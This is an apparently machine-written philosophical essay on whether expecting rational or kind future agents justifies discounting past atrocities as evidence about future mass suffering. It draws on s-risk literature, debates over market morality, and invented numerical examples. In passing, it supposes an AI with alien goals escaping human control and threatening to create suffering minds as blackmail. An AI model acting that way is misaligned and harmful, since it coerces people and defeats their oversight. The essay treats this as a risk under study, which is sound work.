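# Assuming rational or benevolent future agents as a reason to discount historical cruelty

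## Background: past cruelty as evidence about future suffering

Anyone who tries to estimate how much suffering the far future will hold has little to go on except the past. The past includes slavery, massacre and man-made famine, and some writers take that record as a warning about what later, more powerful civilisations could do. Others think the warning is weak. Future agents, on this view, will be too rational to waste effort on cruelty or too kind to want it, so the worst episodes of history mostly describe people who will no longer be in charge. ("Agent" here covers anything that makes choices and acts on them: a person, a state, a company, an AI system.)

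The two sides can agree on all the historical facts and still disagree about how much weight to give them. Below, "cruelty" means severe suffering that an agent inflicts on purpose or knowingly accepts, and "benevolence" means caring about others' welfare for its own sake. "The discount" means giving past cruelty less weight as evidence about the future because one assumes that future agents will be rational or benevolent.

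### Why anyone consults the record

History can help in estimating the risk of any rare event. Detailed stories about how things might go wrong are mostly too specific to be probable, as *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out, whereas a count of past events at least starts from things that happened. Past cruelty may also share causes with future suffering. *Non-Negligible*, an essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that works on worst-case futures, argues that suffering on a new scale could come from old sources: people who want to hurt others, incentives that make harm easy to ignore, and nature. If those sources still exist, the suffering they caused in the past is evidence about what they could cause in the future.

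*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on mass violence since 1800, counts 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people. They caused 266 million deaths, 181 million of them in the ten worst events. Fanatical ideology was a major driver in eight of those ten. Deliberate killing is evidence about future suffering because it reveals what people want for its own sake in a way that accidents do not. A civilisation with very advanced technology would suffer few accidents and would get most of what it aimed at, so its aims would determine how much suffering there was.

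The essay leaves accidental famines out of its count because it assumes future agents will be competent, which already discounts a whole class of past disasters to near zero. The count also excludes the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed over 15 million people but mostly before 1800, and it excludes factory farming. Profit was a major motive in those cases, so fanaticism would probably look less dominant in a list that included them. Deaths are also an imperfect measure of suffering, as the essay concedes with the example of North Korea, where the regime has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades but most of the 26 million inhabitants live in misery.

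People have also made this optimistic assumption in the past. Vinding's *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes* recalls two early defenders of animals. Lewis Gompertz wrote in 1824 that the evils of life would be put right in the course of time, and J. Howard Moore predicted in 1906 that his views would one day be public opinion and law. Factory farming came after both predictions. Vinding also suspects that the average German in 1900 would have thought what Germany was doing by 1942 very unlikely. He picked these cases because the optimists in them were wrong, but people who predicted the end of legal slavery were right. The examples don't show that moral progress fails, but they do show that sincere confidence in it, even among thoughtful people, is weak evidence that it will come when expected.

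In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a statistical curve that fits the death tolls of terrorist attacks and extended it to the death of everyone on Earth. This gave a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advises readers not to take that number very seriously, because extinction lies so far from the data. The same caution applies to suffering: we can learn from the historical record which causes of mass suffering are real and what keeps them going, but it is a poor guide to how large the largest case could be.

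### S-risks and Baumann's three types

The futures that worry these writers are called s-risks, short for suffering risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines them as events that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", judged relative to how much suffering the future is expected to hold anyway. The researcher Tobias Baumann later defined them in terms of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all that has existed on Earth so far (quoted in Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, 2025). This report uses Baumann's definition because it makes the comparison with history explicit.

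A future can qualify even if most lives in it go well. The 2016 text gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. There would be only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, but the total misery would still be far greater than Earth has ever contained.

No suffering in history has been great enough to count as an s-risk. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, says that even animal agriculture falls short, since the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, guesses that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but says it is hard to tell because fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing them.

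Baumann sorts s-risks by how they would come about:

- **Agential** s-risks arise when an agent actively wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or a wish for revenge. The Holocaust is a historical case of the same kind on a smaller scale.
- **Incidental** s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal produces a lot of suffering along the way. The agent is indifferent to the suffering, or would prefer to avoid it but won't pay what that costs. Slavery is the usual historical example.
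- **Natural** s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. Wild animals have died of hunger, disease and predation for as long as there have been animals.

No agent causes natural suffering, so assumptions about the character of future agents are relevant to it only in predicting whether someone will later choose to relieve it. The rest of this discussion therefore leaves natural suffering out.

### Four mechanisms

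The agential and incidental categories are still too coarse to judge whether the discount is justified, because each includes agents who would react quite differently to becoming more rational or better informed. Splitting each category in two gives four mechanisms by which agents cause mass suffering.

| Mechanism | What the suffering is to the agent | Baumann's type | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
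| Cruelty as an end | The goal, or part of it | Agential | The Holocaust |
| Threat | A means of making others comply | Agential | North Korea's political prison camps |
| By-product of profitable use | A cost that falls on somebody else | Incidental | Forced labour in King Leopold's Congo |
| Mistaken plan | A result the agent did not foresee | Incidental, on a wide reading | The famine of China's Great Leap Forward |

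Baumann classes threats as agential. His example is a war in which one side tries to make the other yield by threatening to bring about the worst outcome it can. 80,000 Hours similarly lists "negative-sum strategic interactions", meaning conflicts that leave the parties worse off in total, among the agential causes. This classification is reasonable because the harm is deliberate. But a sadist will stop if he no longer enjoys other people's pain, whereas an agent who makes threats wants obedience and may never have enjoyed the pain at all.

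Mistaken plans fit Baumann's description of incidental suffering less neatly, because he describes efficient means to a goal, and a plan that starves the people it was supposed to feed is not an efficient means to its goal. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines incidental suffering more broadly, as a side effect of what agents do when they are not trying to cause large amounts of suffering. This definition covers both the planner and the slaveholder. The two differ in what they know, since a well-meaning planner would have a reason to drop the plan if he learned where it leads, whereas the slaveholder can already see the conditions of his slaves every day.

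Under the definition above, a mistaken plan is not cruelty, so this section counts it separately. It becomes cruelty if the planner learns of the deaths and carries on, because he then knowingly accepts them.

Institutions usually work through more than one mechanism. The guide describes the suffering that slaveholders caused as mostly unintentional, permitted because the victims did not count morally to them, but it makes an exception for corporal punishment. That exception is large, because the labour depended on the threat of whipping, while overwork and poor food were by-products of getting labour cheaply. When a historical case is used to support a conclusion about the future, it therefore helps to identify which part of the case supports it.

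### Three senses of "rational"

The claim that future agents will be rational can mean at least three things, and an argument can shift from one meaning to another without anybody noticing.

In the thinnest sense, which philosophers call instrumental rationality, an agent is rational if it chooses effective means to its goals, whatever they are. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide uses a similar sense when it treats highly capable AI systems as rational players in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. It warns that the known causes of conflict between rational people would then apply to these systems too.

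In business and much of economics, "rational" often means maximising profit. Baumann (2017) relies on this idea in *S-risk FAQ*, without using the word, when he observes that people tend to adopt the most economically efficient solution to a problem, often irrespective of the suffering it involves. Profit is only one possible goal, so something can be a rational means to a goal without being profitable. The Nazi regime's industrial apparatus for killing six million Jews and others was horribly effective for that purpose, and it did not have to make money.

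In the most demanding sense, the moral one, an agent is rational if it responds correctly to moral reasons, so that it sees another being's agony as a reason not to cause it and acts accordingly. People who praise reason in everyday speech tend to mean something closer to this. In the essay on fanaticism, for instance, the people furthest from the fanatic are the few who follow reason and evidence and "act with benevolence towards all", as though benevolence came with following reason. Perhaps it does, but that is a substantial claim, and showing that future agents will be good at getting what they want is not enough to establish it.

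An invented case shows how cruelty can come from calculation without malice. An overseer of twenty enslaved cotton pickers takes no pleasure in whipping them and bears nobody a grudge. He has found that if he whips one picker in front of the others, the injured person picks 40 pounds less the next day, while each of the other nineteen, out of fear, picks 5 pounds more. The gang picks 55 pounds more overall, so he does it. He stops when rain has ruined the crop and there is nothing more to pick. He also stops if the owner moves him to a gang of eight, because the other seven would pick only 35 pounds more in total, which is less than the 40 pounds lost.

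This man is instrumentally rational and maximises the owner's profit. He is also cruel, both by any ordinary standard and by the definition above, because he inflicts severe pain on purpose. Making him better at arithmetic would only make him more exact about when to hurt the pickers. He does not count their pain in his accounts, and neither of the first two senses of "rational" requires him to.

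A defender of the discount could answer that such a man is not really rational, because a fully rational person would see that the pickers' pain matters. That may well be right in the moral sense of "rational", but the defender then needs a reason to expect future agents to be rational in that sense. Growing skill, wealth or intelligence is not enough on its own to justify that expectation. I also made up the numbers in the accounts to suit the overseer, so the example doesn't show whether cruelty was profitable for real slaveholders, which is a question for economic history.

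### The discount as a weight

Statisticians who run clinical trials face a milder version of the same problem. They have data from an earlier trial and want to use it in a new one, but the old patients may differ from the new. One standard remedy, the power prior, gives the old data a weight between 0 and 1. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes the scale: 0 stands for complete disagreement between the old cases and the new, 1 for complete agreement. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the unknown quantity, $D$ for the old data and $w$ for the weight,

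$$\text{belief after the old data} \;\propto\; L(\theta \mid D)^{w} \times \text{belief before},$$

where $L(\theta \mid D)$, the likelihood, measures how well each value of $\theta$ fits the old data. In effect each old patient counts as a fraction of a patient, as *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains, so a hundred patients at a weight of 0.3 count as thirty.

Suppose that 9 of 10 patients recovered in the old trial, and that the starting belief counts as one recovery and one failure. At full weight, the expected recovery rate is 10 out of 12, or 83%. At a weight of one half, the old trial counts as 4.5 recoveries in 5 patients, and the rate is 5.5 out of 7, or 79%. At a weight of 0, the rate stays at its starting value of 50%.

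We can weight past cruelty in the same way. A past case gets a weight of 1 if it is as informative about future agents as it would be if they were just like the people who committed it, and 0 if it is uninformative about them. The discount is 1 minus the weight, so a weight of 0.3 is a discount of 70%. Even a total discount only returns a person to the belief they held before looking at history. It gives no reason to expect kindness, which needs separate evidence.

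In medicine, the weight on old data has a ceiling of 1 because, as *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* notes, it generally makes no sense to count old data for more than current data. The same ceiling can apply to atrocities even though Baumann thinks new technology could multiply the harm that a sadist does, because the weight concerns whether the mechanism behind the past case would still operate, not how much harm a future case would do.

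Choosing the weight is the hard part, and the main criticism of the power prior in medicine is that nobody knows quite how to do it. A disciplined way to choose it for atrocities is to list what would have to be true for a past case to lose its relevance, check those premises one at a time, and let each lower the weight only as far as the evidence for it supports. Otherwise it is easy to pick a weight that suits one's temperament and call it a judgement about rationality. The weight may fall for some mechanisms of cruelty and not for others. For example, good evidence that future rulers will lack sadistic tastes would lower the weight of a massacre driven by hatred, but not the weight of the overseer's accounts.

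## Writing the argument out as separate premises

Three published arguments together contain most of what a defender of the discount needs to show. They concern the slightly different question of whether a future with humans in it would hold more good than bad. That difference matters because a future that is good on balance can still contain an s-risk. But all three include reasons why past cruelty might not continue, and those reasons are easier to test one at a time.

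### West's argument from laziness

In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West (2017) explains how he stopped being a pessimist. He had been pessimistic because of how farming treats animals. The United States, with about 320 million people, kills around ten billion farmed land animals a year, and technology had made their lives worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outdoors some of the time, because birds kept inside developed vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins removed that need, and antibiotics let farmers pack the birds more tightly. West reasoned that if the trend continued, more technology would mean more misery.

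Over lunch in late 2014, a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of helping others, pointed out that people don't actively want chickens to suffer. They want food that tastes good and takes little effort to get, and at present the easiest way to get it is cruel. So the thing to ask about any future technology is whether the easiest method will still be the cruel one. West came to think that it probably won't be, and he set out the reasoning in eight steps:

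1. People are mostly lazy, not evil.
2. So suffering will persist only where it saves somebody effort.
3. The most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering.
4. So people will move towards painless solutions as technology improves.
5. People will also make a small effort to reduce suffering.
6. Technology will shrink the effort this takes.
7. So the future will contain less net suffering.
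8. So the future will be good.

Cars and trucks replaced horses and mules in this way, without anyone needing to care about the animals. For the same reason, West expects meat produced without a conscious animal to replace factory farming, and machines that feel nothing to replace enslaved cocoa workers.

The list contains two arguments about cost. Let $c$ be the extra cost of the humane method and $w$ the most that a buyer will pay to avoid cruelty. The buyer chooses the humane method when $c \le w$. According to steps 3 and 4, $c$ will fall to zero or below, so even a completely indifferent buyer will switch. Steps 5 and 6 require only that $w$ is positive and $c$ keeps falling. Suppose a chocolate bar costs \$2.00 if the cocoa comes from forced labour and \$2.30 if it doesn't, and a buyer will pay 10 cents extra to avoid forced labour. She buys the forced-labour bar. If machines bring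 the price of the humane bar down to \$2.08, she switches, although the forced-labour bar is still cheaper.

West supports the claim that $w$ is positive by citing vegans, shoppers who pay more for animal products they believe are less inhumane, and the small fraction of consumers who seek out slave-free chocolate. He knows of no large group that pays extra for cruelty. This is decent evidence about the sign of $w$, but it gives little indication of its size, and most consumers still pay nothing extra.

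Several readers who commented under West's post found weak points in the chain. One objected to the word "lazy", since it took work to rebuild chicken housing so that each bird got less space, and suggested "greedy" instead. Others attacked step 3 by listing things for which future people might find conscious minds useful, such as realistic characters in a simulated game, or digital workers that respond to punishment. West agreed that the more uses suffering has, the less reasonable step 3 becomes. (Buhler's 2023 reply to West attacks the supposed link between better technology and less suffering directly.)

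Another commenter cited torture for religious reasons as systematic, unnecessary sadism. West answered that a desire for power seemed a better explanation than a wish for suffering as such. He may well be right, but that only reclassifies the torture as a threat instead of cruelty as an end. Steps 3 and 4 are about waste, and they work for the mule because nobody ploughing a field needs it to feel anything. A ruler who governs by fear does need his victims to suffer, or at least needs his subjects to believe they will.

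Another problem is that total suffering can rise even if the average falls. If average suffering per being fell by 99% while the number of beings grew a thousandfold, as it might if civilisation spread into space, total suffering would be ten times what it is now. After a commenter made this point without the numbers, West changed step 7 to refer to "net" suffering, meaning suffering minus happiness. That repairs the argument as a case for a good future, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much suffering there will be. West himself says that his argument is not a knockdown answer to worries about s-risks.

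### Brauner and Grosse-Holz on opposed preferences

A more abstract argument starts from what future agents will want. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) compare the preferences of future agents with our "reflected" preferences, the ones we would hold after thinking about morality under ideal conditions. They consider only preferences about the world that an agent would keep even if it were unaffected, such as a parent's wish that her children be happy even if she never hears about it, or hatred that gains the hater nothing.

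Future agents' preferences can fall along a spectrum relative to the preferences we would have on reflection. If the two are parallel, future agents value what we would value. If they are orthogonal, future agents care about things we are neutral about, and vice versa. If they are anti-parallel, future agents value exactly what we disvalue. The standard example of an orthogonal agent is an AI system that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no particular aversion to happy lives, just as we have no particular aversion to paperclips.

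Brauner and Grosse-Holz then divide the argument into two cases. If future agents care about moral reflection, they will be better placed for it than we are, because they will probably be more intelligent and more rational, with more time, better philosophy and perhaps machines that let them feel what other beings feel. Their conclusions should then tend towards ours. If they don't care about reflection, or if humans lose control to an AI system, their preferences could be almost anything. The range of possible preferences is so vast that theirs would far more likely be unrelated to ours than directly opposed.

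A little geometry makes the second branch more exact, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't give it themselves. Draw each set of values as an arrow in a space with $n$ independent directions, one for each thing an agent could care about. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are anti-parallel. If one arrow points in a random direction, the cosine averages 0, and its typical size (the root mean square) is

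$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With two directions, the typical cosine is 0.71, so strong opposition is common. With a hundred, it is 0.1, and nearly every random arrow is close to orthogonal. Strong agreement is as rare as strong opposition, so randomness is a reason to expect indifference. Any expectation of kindness has to come from the branch about reflection.

The picture also assumes that values point in random directions. Human hatred is directed at other people, and a wish for revenge is a wish about somebody's welfare, which is the one direction that matters here. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that sadistic, hateful and vengeful preferences exist. They reply on empirical grounds that societies have rules against hurting (some) others but none against helping them, that there has been a long trend away from violence, and that most of the suffering people cause today comes from indifference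 or laziness. They admit that this is hard to quantify.

Even a perfectly orthogonal agent could cause suffering on purpose. The paperclip maker could threaten to create suffering minds unless someone who cares about suffering gives it steel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention this kind of blackmail and expect it to use few resources, because they think uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. That claim about how rational agents bargain needs a separate defence, since the rarity of opposed preferences doesn't support it.

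### MacAskill's asymmetry

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a simpler version of the argument in his book *What We Owe the Future*, and he explained it in an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that some agents systematically pursue good things because they are good, but very few systematically pursue bad things because they are bad. He said it isn't hard to tell a story in which people get through the present risks, deliberate for a long time, work out what is good and set about producing the best possible future. In the corresponding story for the worst future, everyone gets together and decides to make the worst possible world, which he found very hard to believe.

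MacAskill called this argument very powerful, though he had said earlier in the interview that all the arguments on this question, empirical and theoretical, are pretty weak as evidence. In the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) describes the book's conclusion about the future as speculative.

The asymmetry is probably true, but it was also true in the past. Very few people in 1790 or 1940 pursued evil because it was evil. Slave traders wanted money, and the fanatics behind most of the deadliest events since 1800 generally thought they were serving something good, such as a nation, a race or a revolution. MacAskill allows for both, granting that self-interest has bad side effects and that people can be confused about what is good. But if the asymmetry held while the historical record was being made, it can't by itself be a reason to think that the record is out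 of date. The discount also requires some change between past and future agents. West proposes that technology will change what is cheap. MacAskill expects the change to come from the long deliberation, and he and Moorhouse later examined, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, whether most people with power would converge on the good.

The comparison of extremes also leaves out everything in between. Plantations and factory farms are nowhere near the worst possible world, and even an s-risk could fall well short of it.

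MacAskill has another reason for optimism that bears more closely on slavery. He distinguishes agents, who can plan and change their circumstances, from beings that are conscious but can't control what happens to them. He expects the far future to consist mainly of agents, who will use their control to make their own lives good. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added the condition that society effectively prohibits future forms of slavery, and MacAskill agreed. Much of the argument depends on that condition, because enslaved people could plan and had good reason to leave, and the institution existed to stop them. Cooperation is limited in a similar way, since it protects those who have something to offer or can make trouble, and the worst-treated beings in history have usually been those who could do neither.

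### Rare sadists and common side effects

The main logical objection applies to every version of the argument that relies on malice being rare. If sadists are rare, little suffering will come from sadism, but that doesn't tell us how much will come from people who want something else and find that causing suffering is an easy way to get it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede this. They write that harmful side effects "could be devastating" if future agents are indifferent to beings that matter, and that side effects have outweighed intended benefits before. Their examples are war for resources, factory farming and slavery, where they judge that the slave's harm exceeded the owner's gain. On their account, then, the rarity of malice is not a reason to discount two of the largest cases in the historical record.

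One of their two replies concerns what they call sentient "tools", beings that powerful agents create or use for some task, such as farmed animals or digital minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that one could avoid most of the suffering of such beings and still keep most of their productivity, so even a little concern for them could prevent much of it. This is West's inequality with a small $w$ and an even smaller $c$. If this reply is right, past cases should carry less weight. But factory farming gives reason for doubt. Most people around the world say they care about the welfare of farm animals, according to surveys that Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, yet 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also note that indirect questioning suggests people's real concern may be much lower than their stated concern.

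The other reply is that deliberate good could outweigh accidental harm. More agents will want to create happiness than misery, and a mind designed to be happy could hold far more happiness, for the same resources, than a working mind holds suffering as a by-product. But the accidental harm would still exist, and a person who had looked at plantations and predicted that powerful agents would go on using powerless ones would have been right. So the reply supports a positive total but doesn't weaken the historical evidence. Anyone who thinks that happiness in one life can't make up for torture in another will also reject adding the two together.

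Values similar to ours could be dangerous too. Any civilisation that spreads through space will probably contain many people who think that more life is better, because those who think otherwise will tend not to spread. Well-meaning settlers might then fill other planets with wild animals that starve and get eaten. One of West's commenters worried about this case in particular, calling it "misguided benevolence". If a good life needs many ingredients at once while agony needs only pain, a plan that goes half wrong could produce a lot of suffering and little of what its makers wanted.

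### Four premises

The arguments above need four separate claims. If all four were true, none of the four mechanisms would be left.

| Premise | Mechanism it would remove | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty does not pay | By-product of profitable use | West |
| Threats need not be carried out | Threat | Brauner and Grosse-Holz |
| Reflection produces kindness | Cruelty as an end | Brauner and Grosse-Holz; MacAskill |
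| Kind intentions produce kind results | Mistaken plan | MacAskill |

The first premise has to be that the cruel method will stop being profitable for the person who chooses it, or will bring so little extra profit that he gives it up out of mild concern for its victims. This is a claim about private profit, which is easily confused with social efficiency, meaning the largest total benefit once everyone's losses are counted. If slavery harms the slave more than it benefits the owner, it is socially inefficient, but the owner doesn't bear that harm and so has no reason to stop. Proving that cruelty is wasteful for society as a whole would therefore not establish the premise.

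The second premise is that even if rational agents threaten each other, they will settle on the terms the threat would have produced before anyone carries it out. To cover the historical cases, the premise must also apply to exemplary cruelty, in which a ruler makes some people suffer so that others who see it will obey. The suffering comes before the obedience, so a settlement among those still alive does not help the people already used as examples.

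The third premise depends heavily on how much kindness reflection produces. Weak kindness might remove sadism, since a person who cares even slightly about others has some reason not to enjoy their pain, but it would leave profitable cruelty in place wherever the humane alternative requires a larger sacrifice than he is willing to make. Strong kindness would remove suffering caused as a by-product or used as a threat as well, making the first two premises unnecessary. The kindness would also have to reach everyone with power, because one ruler who doesn't share it can still run a slave state or threaten the kind majority with the suffering they most want to prevent.

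Greater competence supports the fourth premise most obviously, because a planner who can predict the results of a plan is less likely to starve people by accident. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge in a footnote that economic and political structures often produce results that don't match what individuals want, and they hope that future agents will have better tools for closing that gap. Without those tools, a society of kind people could go on running a cruel system that few of them would have chosen.

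## Testing the claim that commerce makes people gentler

The idea that cruelty will stop benefiting those who commit it is older than West. Many eighteenth-century writers thought that trade made people gentler and less violent, a claim historians now call the doux commerce thesis, from the French word for gentle or sweet. If the thesis is true, powerful agents would have less reason to hurt anyone in a future with extensive trade, and the cruelties of less commercial ages would be a poor guide to that future. Unlike most claims about moral progress, parts of the thesis can be tested, and economists have done so with experiments and historical data.

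### From Montesquieu to Hirschman

Montesquieu supplied the idea of "doux commerce", although he never used the phrase, as Schumacher notes in an article on David Hume's view of war. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748, in a translation reprinted by Liberty Fund), he called commerce a cure for the most destructive prejudices. He argued that trade had spread knowledge of how other nations lived, and that people had compared those ways of life with their own and become less savage in their manners as a result. But he was more guarded than his followers, and granted a few lines later that commercial laws corrupt the purest morals even while they refine the most barbarous.

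The followers dropped most of the caution. The economist Albert Hirschman collected their statements in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982), an essay on the moral reputation of markets. Thomas Paine called commerce "a pacific system, operating to cordialise mankind" because it made both nations and individuals useful to each other. Hume and Adam Smith credited it with diligence, frugality, punctuality and honesty, all virtues that a man could have while running a slave plantation.

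Sir James Steuart, like Montesquieu, hoped commerce would change how rulers behave as well. A king who seizes property at will frightens wealth away, so a king who depends on commerce has to behave more predictably. Hirschman put this hope at the centre of his 1977 book *The Passions and the Interests*. In his reading, the thinkers of the period had given up on preaching as a way to restrain violent passions, such as the love of glory, and looked to steady self-interest instead.

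Even the best-known advocates doubted that commerce would work everywhere. Montesquieu thought that even trade could not reform despotic states, according to *Oriental Despotism and the Limits of Doux Commerce, from Montesquieu to Raynal* (2023). The Abbé Raynal preferred to change such states through trade rather than force, but conceded that trade could not become established there without coercion. Hume expected commerce to make a country better at war.

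In the nineteenth century a rival view took over, that markets erode the morals they depend on. Hirschman calls this the self-destruction thesis. In a late version from 1976, Fred Hirsch argued that a market economy needs truthfulness, trust and restraint, which it inherited from religion and older communities, and that the habit of pursuing self-interest wears them away. Hirschman complained that the two camps had almost never answered each other.

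Hirschman's explanation for why the thesis that commerce makes people gentler declined should worry its defenders. In his account, commercial expansion was often violent before 1800, but the violence fell mainly on societies in Africa, Asia and America. Europeans stopped describing commerce as gentle after the Industrial Revolution caused havoc in Europe too. If Hirschman is right, the thesis seemed obvious to its first audience partly because the people commerce hurt most lived elsewhere.

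### How trade could restrain a trader

The eighteenth-century texts are vague about how commerce was supposed to make people gentler. There are at least four possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

One argument is that self-interest restrains passion, because people with money at stake are less likely to act on hatred. Human Progress, a website that defends free markets, repeats a modern version from Milton Friedman, who argued that discrimination is weakest where competition is freest. Someone who refuses to deal with people of another colour has fewer offers to choose from and usually loses money as a result. The argument predicts less cruelty where cruelty loses money, but no reduction where it is profitable.

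A trader may also behave well to protect his reputation. Samuel Ricard observed in his handbook of commerce, first published in 1704, that a merchant avoids vice, or at least looks decent, for fear of damaging his credit. This fear should lead him to treat people well if they will deal with him again or talk to others who might. A laboratory study, *Market Institutions and the Evolution of Culture*, suggests how selective this can be. When the market enforced every contract, participants treated one another more or less equally. When they were free to break agreements, they learned to tell the trustworthy from the untrustworthy, but their trust in people in general was the same as in the enforced market. Hirschman points out that in the economist's ideal market, large numbers of anonymous buyers and sellers trade without getting to know each other. Reputation would matter little there, so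 it might restrain traders less in markets closer to that ideal.

Steven Pinker, the psychologist, relies mainly on the idea that a trading partner is worth more alive than dead. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) he lists "gentle commerce" among the historical forces that have reduced violence, because exchange leaves both sides better off while plunder benefits only one. A little arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose a ship's captain can trade with a coastal town for a yearly profit $p$, or raid it once for loot worth $L$, after which nobody there will deal with him again. If he can earn interest at a rate $r$, trading is the better choice when

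$$\frac{p}{r} > L.$$

With a profit of \$1,000 a year and interest at 10%, the trade is worth \$10,000 to him, so he won't raid the town for \$6,000. But if planters across the sea will buy captives, raising the value of a raid to \$15,000, he will raid it. The townspeople are still worth more to him alive than dead, because he can sell only living captives, but this no longer protects them from being enslaved.

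The last of the four explanations is that contact widens sympathy. The sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman quotes, thought that competition drives a seller to guess the customer's innermost wishes, which usually only love can do. This predicts that sellers will be attentive to their customers. Such attentiveness can't be a general effect of contact, because slaveholders had daily contact with enslaved people.

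In all four explanations, the trader holds back because the other person could refuse to buy, sell, lend or work, or could warn others not to. A hen can't take her eggs to another farmer, so none of this protects her. In a survey of research on the origins of moral values, the economist Benjamin Enke describes an emerging consensus that groups differ in how far they extend moral concern partly because morality evolved to support cooperation in production. If that is correct, we should expect moral concern to reach useful partners before it reaches beings who can be used without their cooperation.

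The historian Thomas Haskell proposed an explanation that doesn't require the condition. In "Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility" (1985), he asked why people who had long known about slavery came to feel responsible for it. He gave the example of a stranger starving on the other side of the world. Most of us think it would be good to help, but few of us would sell our belongings and fly there, and we don't feel that we have killed the stranger by staying at home. If there were an easy, routine way to save him, doing nothing would start to look like something we had done. Haskell argued that market life taught people to think this way. Through contracts and long-distance credit, they learned to keep promises over many years and to trace the remote effects of their actions, so more of the world's suffering came to look like their own doing and within their power to stop.

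This version of the thesis would help the discount most, because a person can feel responsible for someone who has nothing to sell. But the habit of tracing consequences only extends a concern that already exists, and Haskell himself said that people must first accept a moral rule that covers strangers. The slave merchants count against the stronger claim that commerce creates this concern. They insured voyages, extended credit across an ocean and planned years ahead. Few people had more practice at tracing distant consequences, yet the trade lasted for more than three centuries.

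### Evidence that markets make people fairer to strangers

The best-known field evidence comes from *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010), which reports bargaining games played by 2,148 people in 15 populations. These ranged from Hadza foragers in Tanzania, who bought none of their food, to workers in Accra and residents of a community in Missouri, who bought all of it. In the simplest game, the Dictator Game, one player divides a day's wage with an anonymous partner who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the partner can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing. The third game adds an onlooker who can pay to fine a stingy divider.

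Henrich and colleagues measured market integration as the percentage of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished, averaged over the community. Offers were higher by roughly 2 to 3.4 percent of the stake in a community 20 percentage points higher on this measure, after adjustment for age, income, education and other factors. This implies a difference of 10 to 17 percent of the stake between a community that buys none of its food and one that buys all of it. Belonging to a world religion (Islam or Christianity) was associated with offers higher by about 6 to 10 percent of the stake, so markets were not the only institution associated with fairness.

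The Dictator Game result supports the thesis most strongly. The partner can't refuse or retaliate, so the higher offers suggest that people in market societies have absorbed a norm of fairness and follow it even when they have nothing to gain. But the players were sharing a windfall, and the game didn't test whether they would hurt someone for profit. The data are also correlational, and would look the same if fair-minded communities found it easier to trade.

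Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, tried to address that last problem using the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He built a market index by counting the concepts related to trade and money in each society's stories, and compared it with how often the stories mentioned moral concepts. One measure was universalism, an emphasis on values such as fairness and tolerance that apply to everyone, as opposed to loyalty to family or homeland. A society one standard deviation higher on the market index scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on universalism, 0.41 higher on trust and 0.29 higher on helpfulness.

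To separate cause from effect, Enke used two geographic features that encouraged trade: closeness to old trade routes, and nearby ecological variety, which gives neighbouring groups different goods to exchange. If these features influenced morals only through trade, any moral differences they predict are effects of markets. The predicted differences in universalism were large, between 1.3 and 1.8 standard deviations. For trust, however, the estimate with the strictest controls fell to 0.25 and could not be distinguished from zero. Enke calls the causal evidence tentative. His method ignores context, so it counts a story that mocks fairness the same as one that praises it. Markets are also only one of several influences. In a 2025 essay for the IMF, Enke connects universalism with looser kinship networks as well.

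Two other studies suggest that commerce largely changes who benefits from good behaviour. One, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), was an experiment on rule-breaking with 543 people in 13 Greenland villages. Villagers who took part in markets behaved more morally towards anonymous strangers than those who did not. Villagers outside the market made more moral decisions when a fellow villager was affected.

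In *Doux Commerce*, Posch and Raz (2025) studied the United States between 1850 and 1920, when railways and migration joined local economies into a national one. People in counties that gained access to markets became more trusting and tolerant and cooperated more with strangers, while support for relatives declined. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Do Markets Make Us Moral?*, the measures included marriages outside the local community, nationally common names for children and the language of local newspapers. Posch and Raz also found that people who moved to better-connected counties had not been unusually universalist beforehand but became more so after they arrived, especially if they worked in commerce-heavy industries. This makes it harder to argue that open-minded people simply moved to where the markets were.

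During the first fifteen years of that period, slavery was still legal in the American South. So for a time, trust and tolerance could rise among people who could trade with each other while millions of others were treated as property. *Is Commerce Good for the Soul?* (Wright, 2018) reviewed a large body of evidence on trust, tolerance and peace, and concluded that markets make us morally better people. That conclusion is reasonable if "better" means fairer to the strangers we might do business with.

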